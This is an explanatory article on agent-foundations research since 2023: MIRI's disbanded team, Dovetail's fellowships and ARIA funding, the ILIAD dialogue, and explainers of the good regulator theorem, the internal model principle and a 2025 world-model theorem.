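# Agent-foundations fellowships and conferences founded since 2023

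## What agent foundations is and where it stood in 2023

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a chess program or a hypothetical machine far more capable than people. Researchers study how such agents should decide, what they can believe, what it means for them to have goals, and what internal structure they must have. They hope to make advanced AI safe, and their work is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend. Since 2023 a few small organisations have started programmes to train researchers in the subject and bring them together, including the Dovetail fellowship, the ILIAD conferences in Berkeley and the AFFINE seminar.

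*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), an online dialogue between Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott, includes a short argument for the work. MacDermott argued that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue, that existing formal theories of agency give little help in understanding or avoiding this, and that better theories seem within reach, mainly because so few people have looked for them. MacDermott expected the last claim to be controversial, and rightly, since a lack of effort is as consistent with an intractable problem as with an easy one.

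### The main questions

Textbook theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei watches the screen and presses buttons. He can hold every possible version of the game in mind and never has to think about himself. The mathematical model of such a player is AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

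Any real machine is in the position of Emmy, a character of Demski and Garrabrant's who is part of her environment, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff. Emmy has to make choices, although her choices are themselves facts about the world. She has to learn with models too small to include the true world, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses that contains the true one and rules out the false ones. If she builds a successor smarter than herself, she needs a reason to trust it. And if she searches widely enough for good plans, the search may produce a sub-agent with its own aims. Demski and Garrabrant treat these as four overlapping parts of a single problem, which they call embedded agency.

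An agent that knows itself well can have trouble evaluating its options. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the ten, the probability of its taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of the five divides zero by zero. Using proofs instead of probabilities creates a worse problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof of one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

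Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of P would imply P can also prove P. So, given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. Nobody would build this agent on purpose, but it shows that "what would happen if I acted otherwise?" has no agreed formal meaning for an agent that can predict itself. A similar problem arises when an agent must decide whether its choice also determines the choices of its exact copies.

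Researchers also study what a system's behaviour implies about its internal structure. A selection theorem shows that any system performing well enough by some criterion must have a certain structure. Researchers hope to use these theorems to learn when a capable system must contain goals or a model of its world, however it was built.

For world models there is now a fairly strong result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, working at Google DeepMind, considered an agent in a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, whose laws never change and whose current state the agent can see. The agent accepts goals with up to n steps, such as "repair the machine by these stages, or else find an engineer". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. Let P be the probability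 that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent that reaches 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the bound is about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.033 for goals of 501. The proof sets the agent either-or goals, such as producing some outcome either at most k times in a run of tries or more than k times. The agent's first move shows which option gives it the better chance, and the value of k at which its choice switches provides an estimate of the probability.

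The theorem is easy to overinterpret. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful about the environment can be extracted from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, and their bound allows for agents that never learn rare events. More importantly, a "world model" here means information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices, and the proof does not establish that the agent uses an internal model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the estimate is worse for the randomised agents. Dovetail's researchers work on the matching question about goals, called the agent structure problem, which is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

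### Empirical and theoretical neighbours

Most alignment research looks quite different. Prosaic alignment, in the sense of the explainer *Alignment research*, deals with systems qualitatively similar to those now in use and leans on experiment, for instance on whether simpler AI systems can help people oversee more advanced ones. An experimenter can try such a proposal on a language model and see whether it fails. Agent foundations mostly lacks that check, because nobody has built the agents it describes. (There are exceptions: Richens and colleagues ran their extraction method on trained agents, and it recovered accurate models even from some that fell well short of the theorem's assumptions.)

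Whether the field's idealised assumptions are a defect depends on what they are for. In the comments on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, one reader compared the work to Newtonian mechanics, which begins with frictionless surfaces and adds friction later. Another preferred a comparison to non-Euclidean geometry, because the field studies a strange alternate world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. A third objected that theories free of such assumptions are a major goal of the field. The Newtonian comparison is more flattering, but it assumes that the idealisations can be removed later, as students of mechanics can check for friction.

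Agent foundations is one part of theoretical alignment, the mathematical work on alignment, which also includes singular learning theory, computational mechanics and debate. Singular learning theory is a statistical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Computational mechanics is a theory of the internal states that an optimal predictor of a random process must keep. Debate is a scheme for supervising capable AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. This research starts from learning, prediction or supervision, and it can make considerable progress without settling what an agent is.

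The boundaries of agent foundations are loose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of active research agendas, lists computational mechanics under the study of existing models, along with Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory. Its theory heading covers Dovetail and several agendas on agency, abstraction and cooperation. Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott used "agent foundations" to mean any conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, and they explicitly wanted something broader than the older tradition of logic and decision theory. Any head count of the field therefore depends on the definition.

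### MIRI and its agent foundations team

That older tradition was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that made agent foundations its primary focus in 2013. In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research but kept an agent foundations team that included Demski and Garrabrant.

Paid posts were scarce elsewhere. Alex Altair, who later founded Dovetail, had worked independently since the beginning of 2022. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes Altair's work as comparable in stage and scope to roughly the start of a PhD. Newcomers also lacked a guide to the field. MacDermott (2023) tried to turn a set of summaries into a literature review with a list of open problems, found this too hard, and posted the summaries as they stood in *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*.

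*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists about three full-time people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme, and $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. It lists $55,000 for a plan to state an AI's goal in wholly formal terms. For AI control, an empirical approach that tests whether safeguards hold against a deliberately misaligned model, it lists nine people and about $6.4 million. The compilers spent only an hour or so on each entry and used public information, so the small figures may well be too low, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

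MIRI supplied much of what stability the field had, but it was already pulling back. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. Lack of money does not explain the change, since MIRI's yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, it projected $5.6 million for 2024, and it held reserves for about two years. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI still described itself as supporting various technical research programmes, though these ranked below its new top priority of public communication and policy change.

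Two months later, MIRI let the team go. According to its June 2024 newsletter, the agent foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and continue independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was progressing. MIRI's leaders praised what the team had done, but decided against giving it a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding.

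MIRI dropped its agent foundations research because it thought AI progress left too little time for it. It did not say that the questions were bad or that the team had answered them badly. But if there are too few years left for a team with long experience of the subject, there are also too few for a newcomer on a fellowship of some months. In the comments on MIRI's newsletter, one reader asked why MIRI would drop this research while campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, since a halt would give the research more time. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep funding it, though the employee thought it was good on balance that the research existed.

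The researchers struggled to find funding after leaving MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski reported being out of a job for a little over a month, with no grant secured, and opened a page for small monthly donations. Demski planned to continue the tiling agents programme, which studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. Another commenter on the newsletter first drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but came to think the team would do better in its own institution, free to raise money and set its agenda. No such institution appeared that summer. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little.

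### The 2023 dialogue

Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott had held their conversation the year before, while the team was still in place. They discussed how to strengthen agent foundations, setting aside whether it is worth doing. Ammann asked what they would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. Gietelink Oldenziel went on to organise the ILIAD conferences, and Ammann was a co-founder of PIBBSS (now PrincInt), a fellowship organisation that became a partner in Iliad's first research programmes.

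MATS, a well-known training programme, pairs junior people with senior alignment researchers. MacDermott proposed a "Reverse MATS", in which a junior person who knows the alignment literature would work as a research assistant to an established academic in a field such as information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The junior partner would be there to catch mistakes that an outsider could build a whole research programme on, such as assuming that a trained system must have the training signal as its goal. Ammann liked the aim but doubted that the effort should rely mainly on junior helpers. Ammann thought that finding senior people takes workshops, conferences and personal networks, because open applications would not work.

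Gietelink Oldenziel argued that academics are won over by seeing that a problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years learning, not by money. He also wanted the field to bet like a venture capitalist on a broad range of highly specific projects. He guessed that at least 90 per cent of academic science is irrelevant or bad, while a few small groups with deep expertise do work that matters. Another suggestion was an introductory course to show academics that conceptual alignment work had real substance. Iliad has since run conferences and a course, roughly in line with the dialogue.

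One commenter complained that the three participants in the discussion had talked about mentorship and grants while nobody looked at the technical problems, even though all such efforts depend on those problems being important and tractable. One of the participants agreed. Another commenter took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the basic concepts of agency are still missing, so focusing on particular problems now would narrow people's thinking too early. This commenter added that Darwin, Faraday and Shannon all began with open-ended exploration. The dispute is typical of a pre-paradigmatic field, which has not yet agreed on its basic questions, concepts and standards of success. It also makes the later programmes hard to judge, since a fellow who spends three months getting less confused has produced something by the second commenter's standard and perhaps nothing by the first's.

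### Two readings of what followed

Agent foundations may have revived since 2023, losing its patron but gaining a broader base of support. Alternatively, the new programmes may only be sustaining a shrinking niche, giving a small group somewhere to meet and a few months' pay without replacing the posts that MIRI ended.

If agent foundations is reviving, more people should have lasting paid work in it than before MIRI's team left. Former fellows should still be working in the field a year or two later, and some mentors should come from outside the earlier group of researchers. If it is still a niche, the same people would keep appearing as fellows, speakers and organisers, and most newcomers would leave for empirical jobs.

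A revival of agent foundations should bring several independent funders and grants that last beyond a single cohort, whereas a niche field would depend on small grants from one or two sources and stop when one of them declined to fund it. Total funding is a poor measure of revival because spending on AI safety as a whole has grown, so a field can receive more each year while its share falls.

Results are the hardest evidence to interpret. In a revival, people outside the originating group should take up its theorems, and researchers should begin to agree on which problems matter. A niche would produce many private agendas, each with its own vocabulary and few readers. The world-model theorem fits neither prediction neatly. It answers a central question of the field, but it came from Google DeepMind, so it shows that people are still working on the field's questions but not that the programmes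 are needed to answer them.

Conference attendance is a less reliable measure of growth in agent foundations than it seems. Attending takes only a few days, and a meeting on theoretical alignment can fill up with people who study neural networks or debate and have no interest in agents as such. Theoretical alignment could therefore grow quickly and fill a hall in Berkeley even while agent foundations shrank within it.

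## Dovetail's fellowship from its first cohort to its ARIA grant

Dovetail grew out of an experiment in leading other people. Its founder, Alex Altair, had more research questions than he could work on alone, but he had never worked in academia. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, he is a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar who dropped out of college twice. He began by leading a project on the agent structure problem at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers join a research lead for some months. Altair needed about six weeks to explain all the parts of the problem, and afterwards he felt that the team had spent most of its three months learning the background.

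For his next attempt, Altair paid people, chose applicants who were more committed to agent foundations, and left room to double the length of the term. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a philanthropic fund that makes small grants, many to individuals, gave him $60,000. In September 2024 he advertised for someone to work with him for about 20 hours a week over three months at $25 an hour, a rate he compared to a graduate student's salary. The fellow could live anywhere, would meet him two to five times a week, and would finish with a write-up, though all of this was negotiable. Altair estimated that his own mathematics was at the level of a second-year graduate student, and he was open to a fellow who knew more and would mentor him.

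Applicants had a 20-minute conversation with Altair and then an hour-long interview about possible projects. He then paid them $200 to write a proposal, which he expected to take four to eight hours, and discussed it with them in a final interview. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow carried over from the AI Safety Camp project. Altair turned people down because they were plainly not interested in agent foundations, their interests were too far from his, their mathematics was too weak, or they were too advanced for him to help. He thought the applicants fell into two clusters, those who already belonged to the field's community and those who were applying to everything related to AI. So fewer than 14 were serious candidates, though one advertisement for part-time work with a lone researcher is a weak test of how many people want to do this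 research.

The biographies cover four people besides Altair, presumably the first cohort. Alfred Harwood had done a physics PhD on feedback loops in quantum mechanics at University College London. He took part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024, so he is almost certainly the fellow who carried over. José Faustino was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo who had first heard of AI safety at a camp for Brazilian students. Dalcy Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard. Daniel C was taking a master's degree in applied mathematics at Imperial College London.

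### How the first cohort worked

Altair let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and they chose four unrelated ones. Their weekly meetings were mostly check-ins, with too little detail for anyone to follow the others' work. Altair also set up a small chat server and invited a few outside researchers, and it was busy enough that he stopped reading every conversation. The fellows started reading papers and textbooks together without being told to. They worked through posts on natural latents, which are hidden variables defined by conditions meant to ensure that different agents arrive at the same concepts, and a textbook on singular learning theory.

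Altair encouraged everyone to write explainers of existing research. He reasoned that fellows spend the early weeks reading unfamiliar papers anyway, and that trying to explain a paper shows them where their understanding stops. He also thought good explanations were scarce because academic incentives push people to write papers that are hard to read.

By early 2025, the fellows had published eight posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this community posts its work. Four were explainers, two contained small original results, and two described ideas not yet formalized. Ku added three shorter notes. Altair built a website and a wiki on the research agenda. He named the group Dovetail because he wanted a set of problems to define it and wanted to be less visible himself.

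The four fellows had earned about $24,000 by mid-February 2025. At $25 an hour, that came to about 240 hours each, or six weeks of full-time work. These were fewer hours than Altair had budgeted for, so he could afford to extend the fellowship by four months. He also looked for contractors to write out proofs of two older theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, but decided it would cost too much. The grant's terms let him keep all the money as salary, but he expected the extension to bring his spending on the project to about $60,000. Before the grant money arrived, he had paid one of the future fellows from his own pocket.

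Altair was pleased with the applicants and the group, but getting people up to speed had again taken about three months, even with fellows who already cared about the subject. He came to think that some of them would have been just as happy working on a shared problem, which would have let them work together and made it easier for him to help. He also wished he had asked them to present their projects to each other a few weeks in.

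### Altair's reasons for the missing papers

The first cohort had produced no papers when Altair reviewed it. He said this was mainly because there were no results to put in them, and that dressing up the existing material as papers would waste readers' time. He did think, though, that the AI safety community around LessWrong was mostly wrong to publish so rarely in academic venues.

To explain the lack of results, Altair compared the fellowship with AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS projects that led to papers. Most of those, he thought, had an empirical core. In three months a team can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run an experiment and write up whatever happened. Other projects had a leader, such as a professor with a lab, who had smaller problems ready to hand out. Agent foundations projects fit neither description, and Altair concluded that useful progress on them takes longer than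 three months.

He also blamed himself. He knew of researchers who had produced, in three months, the kind of result he wanted, and he accepted that the time his fellows spent on explainers left them less time for theorems. He was open to the idea that aiming for papers might lead to more results as well as more papers.

He also had broader doubts about his own ability. In three years of research he had not produced a result, and he couldn't keep up with four technical projects at once, even when he had assigned them himself. In his favor, he had a grant, several people who had chosen to spend their time in his groups, and almost entirely positive anonymous feedback. But he treated these as limited evidence, because he had watched others repeatedly win funding and followers without, in his opinion, using either well.

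There is some support for his view that the time was too short, since six full-time weeks per person is not long to learn a new subject and prove something in it. But Altair had also spread those weeks over four subjects, so each fellow had to find a tractable question largely alone. A theoretical group could have organized the fellowship differently. Both explanations fit the first three months equally well, and only what the group did next could help distinguish them.

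### The ARIA grant

Altair wanted to turn Dovetail into an organisation that could employ people full time for at least a year. He applied for more grants and opened a page for small monthly donations. The larger sum came from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research.

Two Dovetail papers credit their ARIA funding differently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by the fellow Santiago Cifuentes, gives only a project code, MSAI-SE01-P005. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives the same code but attributes the money to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. That attribution is probably a mistake. ARIA also awards smaller grants outside its programmes, called opportunity seeds, and its web page for the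 research area *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 of them, including Dovetail's under Harwood's name. The initials in the code fit the name of that research area, and the call for these seeds explicitly excluded ideas that belonged in Safeguarded AI.

ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* call for proposals, issued in January 2025, offered £10,000 to £500,000 for up to two years. Applicants had to answer five questions in at most three pages. ARIA wanted ideas that would probably not be pursued without its support, and it cared more about the idea and the applicant's motivation than about a CV. The call covered formal theories of what AI systems represent internally, as well as events and training to build up the field. These terms suited a group with no institution behind it and no published papers.

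ARIA gives a ceiling of £500,000 for the seeds but no figure for Dovetail. The most likely figure is £299,760. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), which includes a register of grants signed from July 2025, lists an award of that amount made on 12 August 2025 to an individual, whose name ARIA removed, for 12 months of work in Mathematics for Safe AI. A year from that date ends in mid-August 2026, when Dovetail's funding conditions required its next fellows to finish. The amount is also plausible, since six fellows on Dovetail's 2025 salary would have cost £216,000 for a full year, leaving some money for the two leaders. But over the same summer ARIA made three awards in this research area, of £343,754, £397,258 and £417,729, to Ashgro, a company that holds grants for other projects, and any of them could be Dovetail's. At any of these four amounts, the new grant was more than six times the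 size of the LTFF's.

Harwood now led the group with Altair. They offered the following terms in 2025 and 2026:

| | September 2024 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | LTFF | ARIA | ARIA |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, pro rata | £62,400 a year, pro rata (£30 an hour) |
| Length | 3 months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks, ending by mid-August |
| Extension | A decent chance | Up to a year for some fellows | Only if funding allowed |
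| Fellows | 4 | 4 to 6 planned | 4 to 6 planned |
| Residence | Anywhere | UK preferred | UK only |

Dovetail (2025) sought anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers who was ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics. The leaders repeated Altair's estimate that newcomers need about six weeks to see how the concepts apply to the research problems, which left four weeks of a ten-week term. They warned applicants that results usually take longer than ten weeks and described the fellowship as an extended work trial. Fellows who stayed for a year would produce something roughly every quarter. The plan therefore took account of the main lesson of the first cohort, if enough fellows could stay. Pay was about £17 an hour, less than the first cohort's $25, which was then worth about £19.

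### What the winter cohort produced

At least seven fellows took part in the cohort that began in November 2025, more than its two leaders had planned for. The ratio of fellows to leaders was only slightly better than when Altair led four fellows alone, so the two leaders probably could not follow the projects much more closely than Altair had.

The fellowship ended with a series of public online talks. Dovetail scheduled them individually because there were too many for one day and the fellows were finishing on different dates. On 31 January 2026, Cifuentes spoke about extending the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues, and Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, introduced computational mechanics. In February, Winter Cross argued that robust finite policies must have some structure, Margot Stakenborg spoke about world models, and Guillermo Martin discussed the reward hypothesis,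 the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal. Two other fellows studied which agents a finite-state machine can describe, and what the theory of natural abstractions assumes about the world. Talks at the end of a term are useful to outsiders, but they come too late for the fellows to help each other, which was why Altair had wanted early presentations.

Cifuentes finished a paper dated 4 February 2026, about three months after he joined, so Altair was wrong if he meant that a theoretical project can't produce anything publishable in that time. But the problem was unusually well prepared. Richens and colleagues had already supplied the definitions and a proof, and Dovetail had listed a variant of the question among its sample projects, asking applicants to find a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result. Dovetail's usual ideas are, in its own word, "pre-mathematical",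 and a fellow must express them in a suitable formalism before there is anything to prove. A better explanation than Altair's may be that three months is enough when somebody else has already formalized the problem. Altair had noticed something similar about professors, who have smaller projects ready to give away.

The other paper took much longer. Harwood, Faustino and Altair first posted theirs in February 2026 and revised it in July. They measure how much an agent's best course of action reveals about its environment. In 2024, Altair's first sample project for applicants was to extend an older bound on what a controller can achieve in one step to several steps, or to measure utility instead of entropy. Harwood and colleagues mention an earlier result also limited to one step, and present their own as an account of agents that maximise reward over many steps. The paper appeared about 17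 months after the advertisement, which supports Altair's belief that his kind of question needs more than a term.

The paper also gave Altair a result, after he had doubted himself and said that three years had brought none. But Harwood and Faustino share equal credit for the work, and outsiders can't tell how much his guidance contributed. Working together seems to have helped. Two members of the first cohort and its leader wrote the paper together, while the four separate projects of 2024 had led to none by early 2025. Three of the winter fellows commented on the draft. One paper is little evidence, but it fits Altair's regret about having let everyone work alone.

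Most of the winter cohort's other work was expository. Near the end of the term, Cymbalista was still finishing an explainer of computational mechanics, which he hoped to use later to ask when one random process can count as a model of another. Martin planned a digest of the main theorems on rewards and preferences, and Stakenborg planned a series of posts on the many meanings of "world model". If one explainer can take up most of a fellowship, Altair was right that explainers compete with research for time. They may still be worth writing, since the next cohort has to learn the same background, but it is uncertain how much they help a field that wants new theorems.

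### The UK-only rule

In 2025 Dovetail said only that it was "especially looking for people based in the UK". In its next call, Dovetail (2026) required applicants to live in the UK and be eligible to work there, citing its funding conditions. ARIA requires most seed projects to do more than half of their work in the UK, by both cost and staff time, and makes exceptions for overseas projects that it finds unique or compelling. These terms don't exclude all overseas fellows, and Dovetail did not say which condition it meant. One possible explanation is that the requirement covers the whole project, including Altair's hours, which count as work done abroad because he lives near San Francisco. If many of the winter fellows were also abroad, Dovetail may have needed a cohort based entirely in the UK to bring the UK share back above half.

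Under the 2026 residence rule, Faustino in São Paulo and Ku at Harvard could not have joined the first cohort without moving to the UK, and Faustino went on to share equal credit for one of Dovetail's two papers. Agent foundations has few interested people in any one country, so such a rule harms it more than it would harm a large field. The rule did help by pushing Dovetail to look for mathematicians outside the usual community. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the fellowship in its bulletin, asking for strong research ability in mathematics whether or not the applicant had worked on AI safety. Altair had recruited in 2024 partly by rejecting people with no particular interest in agent foundations, but Dovetail was now inviting people who might never have heard of the field.

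ARIA's timetable also limited who could apply. Applications closed on 17 May, fellows had to start by 1 June, and all work had to end by mid-August. Dovetail expected about two weeks between a candidate's first interview and first day, so anyone who applied at the deadline had no time to spare. It accepted people on a rolling basis and dropped the final interview about the proposal. Students with June exams and anyone who had to give a month's notice would have struggled to take the job, although the leaders were willing to let people work half time.

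Dovetail raised the pay by 73 per cent, so a full-time fellow would earn about £12,000 over the ten weeks. *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026), a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, still gives the old figure of £36,000, but its text is AI-generated and Dovetail's own page is the better source. Dovetail did not explain the increase. Higher pay makes sense for a group that has to fill several places from one country within weeks, and it would also help spend a grant that was about to end.

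The loss of the year-long extension probably matters more than the residence rule. In 2025, newcomers could spend six weeks learning the subject and, if things went well, have most of a year to use it. In 2026, six weeks of learning left four for research, and any further time depended on money that Dovetail did not yet have. The leaders still asked for a write-up and encouraged a talk. They again warned applicants not to expect too much, this time writing that it seems to take longer than ten weeks to get "big results".

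## The theorems Dovetail's fellows work on

Dovetail's fellows mostly study selection theorems. Such a theorem might show that a system has, for example, a world model, general-purpose search or modularity, according to *Our Writings*, the group's list of its own posts. The first cohort concentrated on world models. They examined two results from the 1970s that seem to settle whether a system must have one, and found that both prove much less than their slogans suggest.

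### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that anyone who designs the best and simplest regulator for a system must build a model of that system, even unintentionally. Their paper is notoriously hard to follow. Harwood restated the argument in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* while still a fellow.

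S is the state of the system, which varies by chance. R is the regulator's response, which may depend on S. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. In Harwood's example, S is the weather, R is the heating in a room and Z is the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible and avoids needless randomness, so it never chooses at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the outcomes, where p is the probability of each. The theorem is that a good regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R = f(S) for some function f.

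Harwood works through a case with three equally likely states. In state s1, response r1 gives outcome z1 and response r2 gives z3. In s2, both r2 and r3 give z1. If the regulator tosses a fair coin between r1 and r2 in s1 and gets z1 in the other two states, z1 has probability 5/6, z3 has probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If it always picks r1 in s1, the outcome is always z1 and the entropy falls to zero. The general proof uses the same step to show that a regulator randomising between responses with different outcomes can lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more likely. Tossing a coin between r2 and r3 in s2 would not raise the entropy, but the second condition forbids it.

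The conclusion does not require R to carry any information about S. If the example is changed so that r1 gives z1 in all three states, a regulator that always chooses r1 is good. Its response is a constant function of S, so observing it reveals nothing about the state. Harwood concluded that the theorem is a neat fact about entropy that has little bearing on models, and Richens and colleagues dismiss it for the same reason. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who tried to repair the result in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, called its title and summary the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Low entropy also isn't the same as good regulation in the everyday sense, since a thermostat that held a room at exactly 350°F would score perfectly.

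One commenter on Harwood's explainer objected that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats. A room thermostat senses the room's temperature, Z, but not the weather. Harwood suggested treating the thermostat as a chain of single decisions, one for each moment. The commenter replied that the chain still has no link from the weather to the thermostat, which responds only to the last temperature. The commenter was right about the original theorem, which assumes that the regulator sees S perfectly.

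Harwood relaxed that assumption in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, where the regulator sees only an observation X that is probabilistically related to S, and the outcome can also depend on chance. Wentworth had already shown that a regulator that maximises expected utility, and doesn't randomise needlessly, responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for S, but he left open whether the same holds for minimising entropy. Entropy is more difficult because the best response to one observation depends on what the regulator does after the others. For example, if one response reliably makes the room 18 degrees and another reliably makes it 22, using both still gives a spread of temperatures.

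Harwood's proof gets around this by fixing everything except the probability q with which the regulator picks the first of two responses to one observation. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of two fixed distributions in proportions q and 1 − q. Entropy is a concave function of q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1, and randomising never helps. A good regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated the probabilities of the states from what it saw and then ignored everything else. Harwood stresses that the result restricts only how outputs depend on inputs. A regulator that calculates no probabilities can have the same inputs and outputs as one that does.

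### The internal model principle

The internal model principle comes from the control theorist W. M. Wonham, and its slogan is that a feedback regulator must contain a working model of its environment. Harwood explained the principle in *The Internal Model Principle*, and Faustino presented the algebra behind it in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*.

Let x be the joint state of a controller and its environment. A fixed, deterministic rule α turns x into the next joint state, α(x). A second function, γ, picks out the controller's part of the state. The controller succeeds if it keeps the joint system inside some set of good states forever. Wonham adds two conditions that must hold inside that set. The feedback condition is that the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The motivation is that a regulator receives an error signal when something is wrong, so in a good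 state the controller runs on its own. The detectability condition is that any two different good starting states produce sequences of controller states that differ at some point.

It follows that no two good states share a controller state. If x and y did, then by the feedback condition the controller would go through the same states forever from either starting point. By detectability, the sequences must differ somewhere if x and y are different, so x and y are the same state. The controller also has its own rule of motion, αC, and αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)), so advancing the controller by one step gives the same result as advancing the whole system and then looking at the controller. Wonham argued that, in this sense, the controller models what it regulates.

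Faustino gives two examples that each meet only one of the conditions. In the first, a robot moves one step to the right along the whole numbers each time, and the controller registers only whether the robot's position is even or odd. The controller alternates between "even" and "odd" without outside help, so the feedback condition holds. Detectability fails because starting positions 4 and 6 give identical sequences, and the controller's states don't show that the robot is moving away. In the second, the state is a binary fraction such as 0.1011…, each step deletes the first digit and shifts the rest left, and the controller registers the first digit. Over time its states reveal every digit, so detectability holds. The feedback condition fails because 0.10… and 0.11… give the same controller state but lead to different next ones. In Faustino's simplified version, a system meets both conditions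 exactly when each state of the environment has its own controller state, so the controller has perfect information from the start.

One reader commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Detectability matches states to sequences, the feedback condition matches sequences to controller states, and the theorem then matches states to controller states. Harwood agreed that this was about right. Wonham adds the claim that real controllers meet these conditions when they do their job. But detectability is easy to satisfy, because Harwood would count two states as one if the controller never responds to the difference. If all the even positions count as one state and all the odd positions as another, the robot's controller has a perfect model of a two-state world. By the same method, a controller that never changes has a perfect model of a one-state world, which is as trivial as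 the constant regulator.

Winter Cross, a fellow in the winter cohort, found a smaller fault in the explainer. Harwood had written that the controller and the environment mirror each other exactly. Cross asked whether two joint states could lead to the same next state, and Harwood conceded that they sometimes can, which breaks the step-by-step matching in the explainer. Harwood also asked whether the principle works as a selection theorem, and his answer was somewhere between "sort of" and "no". His follow-up, *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, discusses how the principle would have to change.

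### The 2025 world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues avoid these empty models by defining a model in advance as a set of estimates, with bounded error, of the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. The estimates have to match the actual environment, so a constant function doesn't qualify.

Their environment is the simple one described earlier, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and never acts at random. Its goals combine requirements that something should hold now, at the next step, or eventually. These requirements can form a sequence, and the goal's depth is the number of steps in that sequence. A goal may also offer several sequences joined by "or". An agent that fails any step in a sequence has failed the whole sequence and cannot retry. As before, an agent is competent if its chance of success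 falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ.

An observer who wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, can set the agent a goal with two alternatives, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. If it starts with a, it must then go to s and try a there 50 times, and s′ must follow at most k times. If it starts with a different action, b, it must make the same 50 tries, and s′ must follow more than k times. Since the agent can always get back to s and has no deadline, its best chance of success depends only on p and k.

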